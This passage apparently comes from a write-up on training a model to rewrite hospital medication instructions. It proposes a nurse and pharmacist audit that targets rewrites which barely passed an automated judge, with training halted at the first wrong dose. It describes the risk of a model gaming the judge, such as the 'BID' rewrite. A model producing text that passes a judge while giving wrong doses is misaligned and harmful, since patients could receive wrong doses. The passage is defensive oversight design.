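Every 100 updates, nurses who haven't seen the originals read 300 rewrites that passed, 150 chosen at random and 150 that only just satisfied the judge. They write down how much medicine they would give, how often and under what conditions, and a pharmacist compares their notes with the original instructions. This check works differently from both the parser and the judge, and it also catches rewrites like the one with "BID" if some of the readers are patients. Training stops at the first wrong dose in the random half, or when omissions are more common than in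 the previous audit, and the hospital keeps the last version that passed an audit.

Nobody has tested this combination. Even with no wrong dose in the audit's 150 random rewrites, the true rate of wrong doses could still be as high as 2%, so a pharmacist would have to check each rewritten instruction before a patient receives it.
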